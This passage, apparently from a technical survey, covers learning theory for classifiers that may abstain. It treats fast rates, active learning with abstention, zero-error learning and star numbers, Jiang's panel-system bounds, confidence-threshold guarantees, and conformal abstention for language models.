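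The result needs no assumption about the noise or about whether the class contains the right rule. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy note that if the class lacks the right rule, a learner that always answers can be limited to a rate of 1/√n even with perfectly clean labels. Earlier proofs of faster rates typically assumed that the class contained the right rule and that η stayed away from 1/2.

The factor 1/(t − 1/2) strongly affects how many examples it takes for the new bound to fall below √(d/n). Ignoring constants, with d = 10 it takes about 7,000 examples at t = 0.75 and about 21 million at t = 0.51. With fewer examples, the method still does about as well as ordinary learning, even if a coin toss replaces every abstention. When the problem is realizable, Jiang obtains a bound without the factor 1/(t − 1/2).

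The fast rate also depends on the learner's benchmark. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy compare the learner with the best rule in the class that always answers. Zhu and Nowak (2022) point out in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* that if the benchmark is instead the best rule that may abstain, deciding whether an input's probability is slightly above or below t again takes about 1/ε² labels. The hard cases are now inputs with probabilities near t instead of near 1/2, which is why Herbei and Wegkamp, who compare their learner with Chow's rule, need a margin condition. Kalan and colleagues also use the best abstaining rule as the benchmark for their √(d/n) rate for separate error caps.

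### Choosing which labels to request

In active learning, the learner chooses which inputs to have labeled from a large unlabeled pool. It can use binary search to find a threshold on a line if the labels are clean. Each label halves the interval that contains the threshold, so about 10 labels locate it to within a thousandth of the range, whereas a random sample would need about 1,000. The number of labels needed to reach error ε grows as ln(1/ε) instead of 1/ε, which researchers call exponential savings.

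With arbitrary noise these savings disappear. If all the difficulty comes from one input with a probability near 1/2, the learner has nothing to choose between and still needs about 1/ε² labels. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, restore the savings by allowing abstention at a cost below 1/2. Up to a constant factor, and with the required confidence level fixed, their learner needs

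(d·θ/(t − 1/2)²)·ln²(d/((t − 1/2)ε))

labels to get within ε of the best rule that always answers. Here θ is the disagreement coefficient. It limits how large a share of inputs can be in dispute among rules that each differ from a given rule on a share r of inputs. For thresholds on a line, such rules have cut-offs within r of the given one on either side, measured in shares of inputs, so the disputed share is at most 2r and θ is at most 2. For some other classes θ grows as ε shrinks, which reduces the savings.

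The learner works in rounds and keeps a set of candidate rules. In each round it draws twice as many unlabeled inputs as before, requests labels only where the candidates disagree, and drops the candidates that make too many errors. It then uses its own data to check whether the remaining candidates still disagree a lot. If they do, the data are so noisy that a mid-point rule already beats the best rule that always answers, and the learner stops. If they disagree little, the next round needs labels for only a small share of inputs.

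The table shows how the number of labels scales, leaving out constants, d, θ and the other terms in the logarithm.

| Target excess ε | Without abstention, 1/ε² | t = 0.51 | t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 212,000 | 340 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 477,000 | 760 |
| 0.0001 | 100,000,000 | 848,000 | 1,360 |

In theory, a threshold barely above 1/2 is enough for exponential savings, but the savings are only worthwhile when ε is very small. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy show that the dependence on 1/(t − 1/2)² can't be improved by more than logarithmic factors.

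The learner abstains on at most a 5ε fraction of inputs if random noise flips 10% of the labels, the class contains the best possible rule, and t is at most 0.7. This limit matters because the best rule errs on only 10% of such inputs, so an unnecessary abstention would usually give up a correct prediction.

However, Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's method is generally impractical to run. It has to keep track of every surviving candidate and repeatedly find the one with the fewest errors, which is NP-hard even for linear rules. Zhu and Nowak developed the first efficient alternative by returning to estimates of η. Their learner fits these estimates by least squares and calculates a lower and an upper bound on η(x) for each input. It treats the input as follows:

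- If both bounds are between 1 − t and t, it abstains and requests no label.
- If both bounds are on the same side of 1/2 and at least one is outside that range, it answers and requests no label.
- Otherwise it requests the label.

In the first case, the learner avoids wasting labels on noise. If the labels of many inputs are pure coin tosses, a learner that requests a label whenever it is unsure which answer is more likely will keep requesting labels for those inputs, even though more labels can't improve its answers. Zhu and Nowak's learner stops requesting them once it knows that η(x) is close enough to 1/2 to abstain.

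The number of labels still grows as 1/(t − 1/2)² times a power of ln(1/ε), which *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives as roughly the third power. For some finite sets of candidate functions, the number of labels that another version of the method needs doesn't depend on ε, as in the case of a single input. Zhu and Nowak's method is efficient, but their main result assumes that the class of estimates contains the true η. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy don't need this assumption, and Zhu and Nowak relax it in an extension that allows for a misspecified class.

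## The number of examples needed at each threshold

In a realizable problem, where some rule in the hypothesis class labels everything correctly, the learner's uncertainty comes only from having too few examples. The number it needs depends on the class and on the threshold t.

### Learning without errors

At t = 1 no risk of an error is acceptable, so the learner may answer only when it is certain. An unlucky sample may leave it able to answer few questions, but must never lead it to a wrong answer. Jiang traces this requirement to Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan, who studied it in 1988 as "reliable and probably useful" learning. El-Yaniv and Wiener call it perfect learning.

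The best strategy is to keep every rule that fits the whole sample, a set called the version space, and to answer on a new input only when all of these rules agree on its label. Otherwise the learner abstains. The right rule always fits the sample, so it is in the version space, and any label on which all the rules agree must be correct.

No other zero-error learner can answer more often. If two of the remaining rules disagree about an input, either could be right, so any answer could be wrong. Hanneke's *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) therefore gives the highest possible coverage as 1 minus the probability that the remaining rules disagree. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that abstaining when the rules disagree is different from the common practice of putting a cut-off on a confidence score.

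Balsubramani warns that storing the whole version space can take exponential memory. For linear rules, El-Yaniv and Wiener avoid this by adding the new input to the sample, once with a positive label and once with a negative one, and checking each time whether some linear rule still fits every example. If both labels fit, the learner abstains, and if only one fits, it predicts that label.

The guarantee holds only if the problem is realizable. Suppose the true cut-off on a line is 0.3, and somebody mislabels an example at 0.35 as negative. If the other examples don't contradict that label, the learner will be wrongly certain that everything between 0.3 and 0.35 is negative.

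### An easy class and a hopeless one

For the earlier sample on a line, with negatives up to 0.35 and positives from 0.6, a zero-error threshold learner abstains only between those two points. To see how often this happens in general, draw n + 1 inputs from the same distribution and pick one of them at random as the test, leaving n examples. The learner can be in doubt only if the test input is the largest of the negatives or the smallest of the positives. Any other input has a labeled example between it and the cut-off, which settles its label. At most two of the n + 1 choices therefore lead to an abstention, so

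expected abstention rate ≤ 2/(n + 1)

With 99 examples this is 2%, whatever the distribution of the inputs.

Suppose each rule labels the inside of a rectangle in the plane positive and everything else negative. Suppose also that the inputs are spread evenly over a square and the true rectangle is outside it, so every example is negative. Even after a million examples, a new point could still be positive, because a small enough rectangle around it contains none of the examples. The learner therefore has to abstain on every new point, however many examples it has seen. A learner that always answered "negative" would never be wrong here, but it couldn't be certain of that. Jiang cites a 1995 proof by Jyrki Kivinen that no finite number of examples is enough for zero-error learning of rectangles in two or more dimensions.

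El-Yaniv and Wiener prove a similar result for linear rules: for some distributions, any learner that guarantees zero errors has to abstain on everything. One example is a distribution over points on a parabola. The tangent at any point has all the other points on one side, so a linear rule can label that point positive and the rest negative. If all the examples are negative, any unseen point could still be the one positive point, so the learner has to abstain on it.

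These are worst cases, and zero-error learning can do much better on easier ones. Intervals on a line have the same problem as rectangles when all the examples are negative, but once the learner has seen a positive example, only the gaps at the two ends of the interval are in doubt. By the same counting argument, at most four of the n + 1 inputs can then cause an abstention. If the true interval contains 10% of inputs, 99 examples will almost certainly include a positive one, and the expected abstention rate is at most about 4%. For linear rules, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that coverage approaches 100% if the inputs come from a mixture of finitely many Gaussian distributions, even when the learner doesn't know which ones.

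### The star number

*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) introduced the star number, which separates the easy classes from the hopeless ones. The star number is the largest s for which there are a rule in the class and s inputs such that, for each input, another rule in the class differs from the first on that input and agrees with it on the other s − 1.

The star number of thresholds is 2. If the hub's cut-off lies between two inputs, moving it left or right past the nearer input on that side changes only that input's label. A third input would be farther away on one side, so the cut-off couldn't change its label without also changing the label of a nearer input. Intervals, rectangles, and linear rules with two or more features all have an infinite star number. Hanneke and Yang also consider intervals on [0, 1] with a minimum width w, whose star number is between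 ⌊2/w⌋ and ⌊2/w⌋ + 2. A minimum width of 0.1 therefore reduces the star number from infinity to between 20 and 22.

The star number is at least as large as the VC dimension, because a class that can label some points in every possible way can also change one label at a time. The star number can also be far larger. Balsubramani gives the example of rules that each label exactly one input positive. With ten yes-or-no features there are 1,024 inputs, and a zero-error learner may have to see 1,023 of them before it is sure of every label. The VC dimension of this class is only 1, and a learner that answers "negative" until it has seen the positive input makes at most one mistake.

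The counting argument for thresholds works for every class. Hide the label of one of n + 1 inputs. The zero-error learner abstains only if some rule agrees with all the other labels and disagrees on the hidden one. The inputs for which this is possible form a wheel with the true rule at the hub, so there are at most s of them. Jiang proves a lower bound of the same form, so for the best zero-error learner and the least favorable distribution,

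0.18·min{s, n + 1}/(n + 1) ≤ expected abstention rate ≤ min{s, n + 1}/(n + 1)

where 0.18 is 1/(2e). The lower bound requires a nontrivial class, meaning one with two rules that agree on some input and disagree on another.

### Allowing errors at a price

With a finite penalty, the learner can also answer some of the inputs on which the remaining rules disagree. El-Yaniv and Wiener propose answering a random share of them. Suppose the remaining rules agree on 80% of inputs, and the learner's chosen rule is wrong on 5% of all inputs. Those errors all fall within the disputed 20%, so the rule is wrong on 25% of the disputed inputs. Answering a random half of them raises coverage to 90%, with a selective risk of 2.5/90, or about 2.8%.

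If the learner knew only these numbers, it would answer all the disputed inputs when t is below 0.75 and none when t is above 0.75. But it doesn't know its error rate, and some disputed inputs may be much safer to answer than others. Jiang's *Answer or Abstain* (November 2026) determines, up to constant factors, how well the best possible learner can do at every threshold.

Jiang measures how far the learner's average score falls short of the perfect score of 1. A correct answer has no shortfall, an abstention has a shortfall of 1, and a wrong answer has a shortfall of

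K = 1 + λ = 1/(1 − t)

which is 4 at t = 0.75 and 10 at t = 0.9. A learner's worst-case shortfall is its expected shortfall for the least favorable input distribution and true rule, averaged over random samples of size n. The abstention gain is the ratio between the lowest worst-case shortfall of learners that must always answer and that of learners that may abstain. A gain of 5 means that having to answer everything makes the shortfall five times as large.

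Up to t = 1/2, the gain is exactly 1 because a coin toss is no worse than abstaining. A coin toss has an average shortfall of K/2, so above t = 1/2, replacing every abstention with a coin toss multiplies the total shortfall by at most K/2. The gain is therefore at most 2 at t = 0.75 and 5 at t = 0.9. The class determines how much of this gain a learner can obtain.

### Cubes and stars

Jiang again considers n + 1 inputs, hides one label at a time, and adds up the learner's shortfalls. If F is the smallest total a learner can guarantee whatever the inputs and true rule, the worst-case shortfall is at most F/(n + 1) and, for nontrivial classes, at least 0.18F/(n + 1). The simplest cases are a cube, where the labels vary independently, and a star, where exceptions are rare.

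In the cube, d inputs can have any combination of labels, so the visible labels give no information about the hidden one. When the true labels are coin tosses, each hidden label adds 1 to the total if the learner abstains and K/2 on average if it guesses. The total is d for abstaining and dK/2 for guessing, so abstaining lowers the total by the full factor of K/2.

In the star, at most one of the m inputs has a label other than the default. The learner is in doubt when every label it sees is the default. Suppose it then abstains with probability q and otherwise answers with the default.

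- If there is no exception, the total is mq, because the learner is in doubt about each of the m inputs in turn.
- If there is an exception, the learner is in doubt only when its label is the hidden one, and the total is q + K(1 − q).

The best q makes the two totals equal, which gives q = K/(m + λ) and a total of Km/(m + λ). With 100 inputs and t = 0.9, the total is 9.2, and when in doubt the learner abstains only 9% of the time. A learner that can't abstain does best by occasionally guessing that the hidden input is an exception, for a total of Km/(m + 1), or 9.9. This is only 8% higher, although the limit is a factor of 5.

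The difference comes from how uncertain the doubtful labels are. In a cube, a hidden label is equally likely to be either value, so guessing has a much larger expected shortfall than abstaining when the penalty is high. In a star, the learner's hardest case is when the chance of an exception is exactly 1 − t. The default answer then has the same expected shortfall as abstaining, so the option to abstain hardly helps.

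### Panel systems

Many classes combine stars and cubes. One example is the class of all labelings of 100 inputs with at most three exceptions to a default label. At t = 0.9, neither a single star nor a cube of three free labels accounts for most of the difficulty, because the star allows only one exception and the cube leaves out the other 97 inputs.

Jiang captures such cases with panel systems. A panel system has a lower layer of sets that each contain k − 1 inputs and an upper layer of sets that each contain k inputs. Let a be the smallest number of upper sets around any one lower set, and let b be the smallest number of lower sets inside any one upper set. Both must be at least 1. The value of the system is

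min{a, λb}

Each set contains the exceptions to a default labeling, which may mix positive and negative labels. The class shatters the system if, for every set in either layer, some rule in the class disagrees with the default labeling on exactly the inputs in that set, among the inputs considered.

| Structure | Lower layer | Upper layer | a | b | Value at λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star with 100 inputs | no exceptions | one exception | 100 | 1 | 9 |
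| Cube with 4 inputs | one exception | two exceptions | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 100 inputs, up to three exceptions | two exceptions | three exceptions | 98 | 3 | 27 |

The value reflects what happens when the learner can't tell whether a hidden input is one more exception. If it abstains in such cases and the truth is in the lower layer, it does so on at least *a* inputs. If it answers that there is no further exception and the truth is in the upper layer, it makes at least *b* errors, each with a shortfall of *K*. A random mixture of the two strategies can't do much better than the smaller of these totals.

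For the lower bound, Jiang makes each labeling in the lower layer λ times as likely as each one in the upper layer. The probability of one more exception is then 1/(1 + λ), which equals 1 − t, so the expected shortfall on every doubtful input is as large as that of abstaining. For the upper bound, Jiang shows that if no learner can keep the total low, the class contains many pairs of labelings that differ on a single input. Repeatedly deleting the labelings that belong to few such pairs leaves a panel system of similar value.

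Let π be the largest value of a panel system that the class shatters on at most n + 1 inputs. For every nontrivial class and every t from 1/2 up to but not including 1,

0.09·π/(n + 1) ≤ worst-case shortfall ≤ 4π/(n + 1)

where 0.09 is 1/(4e). The bounds are about a factor of 43 apart, so the theorem is better at showing how the shortfall grows with the penalty than at predicting it for a given sample. The value π is at least half of min{d, n + 1}, where d is the VC dimension, and at most min{s, n + 1}.

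### Which classes gain from abstaining

The table shows Jiang's results for some common classes when t is at least 1/2. Parities check whether the number of ones among some chosen bits is odd. Conjunctions label an input positive if it has all of some chosen attributes. Halfspaces are the sets that linear rules label positive, and boxes are rectangles in any number of dimensions. "Bounded" means the gain stays below a fixed constant however large K is, provided the sample is large enough.

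| Class | π, up to a constant factor | Abstention gain | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on a line | 1 | grows like K | any n |
| Arbitrary tables with N entries | min{N, n + 1} | exactly K/2 | any n |
| Parities on D bits | min{D, n + 1} | exactly K/2 | any n |
| Copying one of p features | K log₂p/log₂K | grows like log K | K log₂p/log₂K is at most p and at most n + 1 |
| Conjunctions of D attributes | KD/log₂K | grows like log K | K ≤ 2^(D/2) and n + 1 ≥ KD/log₂K |
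| Unions of up to k intervals | kK | bounded | n + 1 ≥ kK |
| Halfspaces in d ≥ 2 dimensions | (d + 1)K | bounded | n + 1 ≥ (d + 1)K |
| Boxes in d dimensions | 2dK | bounded | n + 1 ≥ 2dK |

For thresholds, the zero-error learner has a shortfall of at most 2/(n + 1). A higher penalty can't increase this shortfall because the learner makes no errors. A learner that always answers has a shortfall proportional to K.

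Intervals and halfspaces contain stars of any size, so the shortfall grows in proportion to K whether or not the learner can abstain. In higher dimensions, halfspaces also allow several exceptions at once. If the inputs lie on the curve (x, x², …, x^d), a halfspace can contain any chosen set of up to d/2 of them and no others. When the chosen inputs are at positions s₁, s₂ and so on, the polynomial −(x − s₁)²(x − s₂)²… is zero at those inputs and negative at all the others. Its degree is at most d, so it is a linear function of the d coordinates plus a constant, and the points where that function is at least zero form the halfspace. In ten dimensions, a halfspace can pick out any five inputs, which gives a panel system with b = 5.

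Rules that copy one of many features lie in between because there are too few of them to shatter large panel systems. With 1,023 features and the rule that always answers "negative," there are 1,024 rules, so specifying the right one takes at most 10 bits. A hidden label uses up one bit if it is a fair coin, but only 0.47 bits if it is an exception with probability 0.1. At t = 0.9, the total with abstention is therefore at most 10/0.47, or about 21. Without abstention it is 10 × K/2 = 50.

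The conditions on the sample size matter because, with fewer examples than the VC dimension, the gain grows like K for every class, including halfspaces and boxes. As with a cube, the labels the learner has seen may then give no information about the next one. Growth rates other than the three in the table are also possible. Jiang constructs classes in which inputs belong to groups and positives occur in only a few of the groups. Changing the group size produces gains of every order between a constant and K.

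Jiang's upper bounds on F also give numbers of examples that are sufficient for an average score of at least 0.95, for any input distribution and any true rule in the class. At t = 1, the given number is sufficient for an abstention rate of at most 5% with no errors.

| Class | VC dimension | Star number | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 | t = 0.99 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on a line | 1 | 2 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
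| Arbitrary table with 10 entries | 10 | 10 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Copying one of 1,023 features | 10 | 1,023 | 200 | 250 | 430 | 2,480 | 20,460 |
| Halfspaces in 10 dimensions | at most 11 | infinite | 440 | 880 | 2,200 | 22,000 | no number is enough |

Fewer examples may be enough, but the numbers grow with t as shown, up to constant factors. The last three classes have similar VC dimensions and need similar amounts of data at t = 0.5, but at t = 0.99 the halfspaces need about a hundred times as much data as the table. For thresholds, the number stays at 40 because the learner can abstain. If it had to answer everything, the number would be 200 at t = 0.9 and 2,000 at t = 0.99.

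### Arbitrary tables and unseen items

An arbitrary table is a list of yes-or-no questions whose answers are unrelated, such as whether each of a thousand strangers was born on an even date. The class contains every possible list of answers, so a learner can only memorize. Jiang finds the exact worst-case shortfall for this class.

Let p_x be the probability of question x. The chance that none of n examples contains it is (1 − p_x)ⁿ, so the probability that the next question is one the learner hasn't seen is, on average,

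Σ_x p_x(1 − p_x)ⁿ

For every t of at least 1/2, the best learner repeats the answers it has seen and abstains on all other questions. It never makes an error, so its expected shortfall equals the expected missing mass and doesn't depend on the penalty. A learner that has to answer can only toss a coin for each unseen question, which multiplies the shortfall by K/2, where K = 1/(1 − t). The gain from being able to abstain is this factor, which is exactly 1 at t = 0.5, 2 at t = 0.75 and 5 at t = 0.9, for any number of examples.

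With 100 equally likely questions and 200 examples, the expected missing mass is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The learner that abstains averages 0.87 at all three thresholds. The learner that guesses averages 0.87, 0.73 and 0.33.

The learner can estimate the missing mass as the fraction of its examples whose question occurs exactly once. If 130 of 1,000 training examples are questions that occur only once, then about 13% of future questions are probably new. The estimate works because, among n + 1 random questions, the last one is new exactly when it occurs only once among them. Each question is equally likely to come last, so the expected missing mass after n examples equals the expected fraction of n + 1 examples whose question occurs exactly once. The learner has only n examples, and using the fraction among those overstates the missing mass by at most 1/n on average. I. J. Good published this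 estimate in 1953, and Kalai and Vempala use the same fraction in their lower bound on hallucinations by calibrated language models.

Jiang's identity shows that the missing mass limits every learner on such questions. To score better, a method would have to exploit a connection between the questions, and an arbitrary table has none.

### Why no single dimension is enough

The VC dimension determines the rate up to t = 1/2, and the star number determines it at t = 1. One might hope that the two together would also determine it in between, but they don't. Compare two classes:

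- Ten free labels, less one, together with 100 further inputs of which at most one is an exception.
- 109 inputs of which at most ten are exceptions.

Both classes have a VC dimension of 10 and a star number of 109. At t = 0.9, once the sample includes all the inputs, the total F is at most 9 + 10 = 19 for the first class and at least 50 for the second. The first class has one large star and nine free labels, and each free label adds only 1 to the total because the learner can abstain. In the second class, each of the ten possible exceptions can add as much to the total as a star. With larger classes and higher penalties, the ratio between two such totals can grow in proportion to the smaller of K and d.

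Jiang also rules out any other number D that depends on the class and the penalty but not on the sample size n. If min{D, n + 1}/(n + 1) matched the rate for every class up to constant factors, the upper and lower constants would differ by a factor of at least K/(2e). The proof uses classes that look simple on small samples but more complicated on large ones.

The easiest of these to picture uses a graph where every point has many neighbors and there are no short loops. Each rule labels as positive either no points, one point, or two points joined by an edge. A small set of points contains no loops, so its edges form separate trees, and the largest panel system has a value of about λ. On the whole graph, single points and joined pairs form a panel system with many pairs for each point and b = 2, which raises the value to 2λ. A higher-dimensional version with d points in place of two raises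 the value from about max{d, λ} to about λd. The increase can occur at an arbitrarily large sample size, so a D that fits small samples is too low for large ones.

This impossibility result matters mainly for severe penalties. At t = 0.9, it requires the constants to differ by a factor of at least K/(2e), which is only about 1.8, while the constants in Jiang's results for the VC dimension up to t = 1/2 differ by a factor of about 11. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a single dimension is good enough at the thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 that Kalai and colleagues use. At t = 0.999, where K is 1,000, the constants would have to differ by a factor of at least 184.

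For any one nontrivial class with a finite VC dimension and a fixed penalty, π eventually stops growing, and the shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/n. But no formula based only on the VC dimension, the penalty and π's final value can give the number of examples needed to reach this point.

### Unlucky samples, computation and assumptions

The rate π/n is an average over samples, and an unlucky sample can give a much worse result. With 1,000 examples, there is a 1% chance of missing a given input that makes up 0.46% of future questions. If that input is an exception and the learner answers with the default, this input alone adds 0.046 to the learner's shortfall at t = 0.9. Abstaining on every doubtful input protects against such samples, but on a large star the learner then abstains a lot on ordinary samples too. Jiang proves that for some classes, when penalties are severe, no single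 learner is within a constant factor of the best at every level of confidence.

The learner used to prove the upper bound is also impractical for most classes. For each new input, it solves a linear program over every way the class can label the n + 1 inputs to find the best mixture of answers and abstentions. Halfspaces in ten dimensions can label 1,000 points in more than 10²³ ways, unless the points are specially arranged. For a few classes, a simple rule does about as well. With grouped inputs, for example, the learner can abstain on a new input if its examples include a positive from the same group, and otherwise answer "negative." Jiang leaves open whether conjunctions have a similarly simple rule.

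The theorem assumes two labels, no label noise, and the least favorable distribution of inputs. Jiang also leaves open how the rate depends on 1/(1 − t) for a known distribution, where zero-error learning of linear rules may already work well.

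## Guarantees for a threshold on a confidence score

Many organizations already have a trained model that gives each answer a confidence score, and they want to choose the cut-off below which it abstains without retraining it. Because the cut-off is a single number, a few hundred or a few thousand labeled examples can support a guarantee about it, even if the model is complicated and its scores are poor.

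### Ranking and calibration

Suppose a model gives five answers. The last column shows the error rate if it gives that answer and all those above it.

| Answer | Confidence | Confidence squared | Correct? | Error rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | yes | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.81 | yes | 0 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.64 | no | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.49 | yes | 1/4 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.36 | no | 2/5 |

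Squaring the scores, like any strictly increasing transformation, keeps the answers in the same order, so the risk-coverage curve stays the same. But at a fixed threshold of 0.75 and λ = 3, the model gives three answers with the original scores, for a total of −1, and two with the squared scores, for a total of 2. The ranking determines which combinations of error rate and coverage the model can reach. Whether the threshold λ/(1 + λ) gives the right combination depends on calibration.

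*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) concludes that recalibrating scores with an increasing function can't improve the trade-off. Temperature scaling, the most common method, is a partial exception. It divides a network's raw outputs by a constant T before turning them into probabilities, which can change how inputs rank by confidence when there are three labels, but not when there are two. In the paper's example, one input has raw outputs of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At T = 1 the network is more confident about the first input, by 0.576 to 0.512. At T = 3 it is more confident about the second, by 0.428 to 0.411. Rabanser and Papernot expect such swaps to be too rare to help much.

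### Choosing the cut-off on held-out data

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give a procedure that needs only a ranking. The user chooses a target error rate r for the answers and a probability δ with which the guarantee may fail. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Take m labeled examples that the model did not train on, and sort them by confidence.
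2. Use the confidence of the middle example as a trial cut-off.
3. Count the n examples that pass and the e errors among them, and calculate an upper bound b on the true error rate.
4. If b is below r, try a lower cut-off, and otherwise a higher one. Halve the remaining range each time, for about log₂ m steps.

The bound b is the solution of

Σ_{j=0}^{e} C(n, j) b^j (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of n examples. If the true error rate were b, a sample with so few errors would have a probability of only δ.

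Suppose a cut-off fixed in advance lets 300 examples pass, and the model gets all of them right. The equation becomes (1 − b)³⁰⁰ = δ, which gives b = 0.99% when δ = 0.05. The user can therefore be 95% confident that the true error rate among answers is below about 1%. A single error would have raised the bound to 1.6%.

Searching for the cut-off weakens this guarantee. If each of ten bounds has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 50%, and a search for high coverage favors cut-offs at which the sample happened to contain few errors. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore divide δ by the number of steps in the search. With 1,000 held-out examples there are ten steps, so each bound is allowed a 0.5% chance of failing. The bound for 300 examples without errors then rises to about 1.8%, and getting it below 1% takes 528 such examples.

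The proof treats the ten cut-offs as fixed, although each one after the first depends on the labels seen so far. A safer correction divides δ by the total number of candidate cut-offs on a grid fixed in advance. With 1,000 candidates, 300 examples without errors give a bound of 3.2%. Alternatively, the user can choose the cut-off on half the data and test it once on the other half, which needs no correction.

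*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) raises another objection to the search. Halving the range works for quantities that move in one direction as the cut-off falls, but the error rate among answers can go up and down, as in the five-item table, so the search may miss a cut-off that meets the target. The user can see when this has happened because the procedure also returns its final bound.

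In their experiments, Geifman and El-Yaniv used softmax confidence, the highest probability in a network's output layer, and set δ to 0.001. In the "top-5" task on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, an answer counts as right if the correct label is among the network's five most probable ones.

| Task | Target error rate | Coverage on test data | Error rate on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
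| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2% | 21.3% | 1.87% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 44.5% | 4.13% |
| ImageNet, one guess | 2% | 25.9% | 1.64% |
| ImageNet, top-5 | 2% | 59.4% | 1.89% |

The guarantee would hold for any score, but with a score that ranks inputs less well, the network would answer fewer of them. On ImageNet at 60% coverage, the top-1 error rate was 10% with softmax confidence and more than 20% with a score based on how much the network's output varies when random neurons are switched off.

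### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues limit a different quantity, the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. They use conformal risk control, which turns the errors on n labeled calibration questions into a limit on the expected error for the next question. The procedure chooses the lowest cut-off at which

(wrong answers among the calibration questions + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ r

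The probability that the model answers the next question wrongly is then at most r, averaged over possible calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration questions and r = 5%, the procedure allows up to 49 wrong answers on those questions.

If the learner knew the right answer to the new question, it could add that question to the calibration set and choose the lowest cut-off at which at most a fraction r of all n + 1 questions get a wrong answer. The probability of a wrong answer to the new question would then be at most r, provided the new question is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. The learner doesn't know the right answer, so it adds 1 to the count of wrong answers in case its own is wrong. This can only make the cut-off stricter, and a stricter cut-off never produces more wrong answers, so the bound still holds.

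The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that every order of the n + 1 questions is equally likely. Questions drawn independently from one fixed source satisfy this. If the calibration questions come from a trivia quiz and the users ask about medicine, the guarantee doesn't apply. Even when it does apply, it bounds only the average error rate, so the error rate on medical questions could be much higher than r if they are a small part of the mix.

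A cap on the overall error rate limits selective risk only weakly when coverage is low. A model that answers 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 40 wrong is within a 5% cap, yet 40% of its answers are wrong. The same cap limits selective risk to 6.25% at 80% coverage, but only to 50% at 10% coverage.

The conformal guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, and an unlucky set can produce a cut-off with a higher risk. Suppose the user wants to be 95% confident that the chosen cut-off keeps the share of wrong answers below 5%. With the binomial bound above, the procedure can allow only 38 errors in 1,000 instead of 49. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler but looser bound, allows 11. The user doesn't have to correct for searching over many cut-offs, because lowering the cut-off never reduces the number of wrong answers. A cut-off that is too low can therefore pass only if the bound fails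 at the one point where the true risk crosses the target.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested conformal abstention on Gemini Pro, a Google language model from 2023. They sampled ten more answers to each question, and their confidence score was the number that the model classified as matching its main answer. On puzzles about when a person could have visited a place, with a 10% cap on wrong answers and 3,200 calibration questions, the model abstained on 11% of questions and answered 6.5% wrongly. When the score was instead the probability of the answer's text, it abstained on 22% and answered 8.4% wrongly. The answers to these puzzles were often long, which makes the probability of the exact wording a poor guide to correctness. On trivia questions with short answers, the two scores did about equally well. Counting matches can't detect an error that the model repeats in every sample.

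The guarantee covers only errors that the grader detects. A standard measure of word overlap misjudged 45 answers in a sample of 100 puzzles. The researchers therefore used the language model as the grader and used 100 hand-checked examples to set its strictness. They calculated that the true error rate could still be up to five percentage points higher than the measured rate, which is a wide margin when the cap is 5% or 10%.

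### Conformal limits on selective risk

The conformal argument is hard to extend to the error rate among answers because the denominator, the number of answers, is random, as *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) avoids the denominator by assigning a loss of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a right one and r to an abstention. The average loss is then at most r exactly when the selective risk is at most r. However, raising the cut-off can now increase the loss by turning a right answer into an abstention, so the earlier proof fails. The paper's guarantee depends instead on how stable the procedure is under small changes to the calibration data.

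*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) considers a finite grid of cut-offs. The expected loss may then exceed the target, but the excess grows only logarithmically with the number of cut-offs and shrinks as the calibration set grows. The paper also proves that, without further assumptions, this rate is the best possible for the selection rule it studies.

A learner might also calibrate only on the questions that it would answer. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) notes that this can destroy exchangeability, because the selected calibration questions may no longer be comparable with the new one. It therefore uses a selection rule that treats all n + 1 questions alike. For language models, *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) proposes a lightweight method whose guarantee holds only asymptotically, in the limit of a large calibration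 set. The paper contrasts this with an earlier method, COIN, which uses upper confidence bounds much as Geifman and El-Yaniv do.

### Selectors trained with the network

All these methods take the score as given. A better score might allow more answers at the same error rate, so several researchers have trained networks to produce one. *SelectiveNet* (2019) describes a network that outputs a prediction, a selection score and an auxiliary prediction. The designer chooses a target coverage before training, and the trained network answers when its selection score is above 0.5. According to *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026), training the auxiliary output on every example keeps the network from fitting only the examples it is confident about.

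*Deep Gamblers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adds abstention as one more class and takes its training loss from betting on horse races. The network divides its money between bets on the labels and a reserve, and training maximizes the long-run growth rate of the money. Suppose there are two labels and a winning bet returns 1.5 times the stake. The best strategy is to bet 70% of the money on the more likely label if its probability is 0.9, 10% if it is 0.7, and nothing if it is 2/3 or less.

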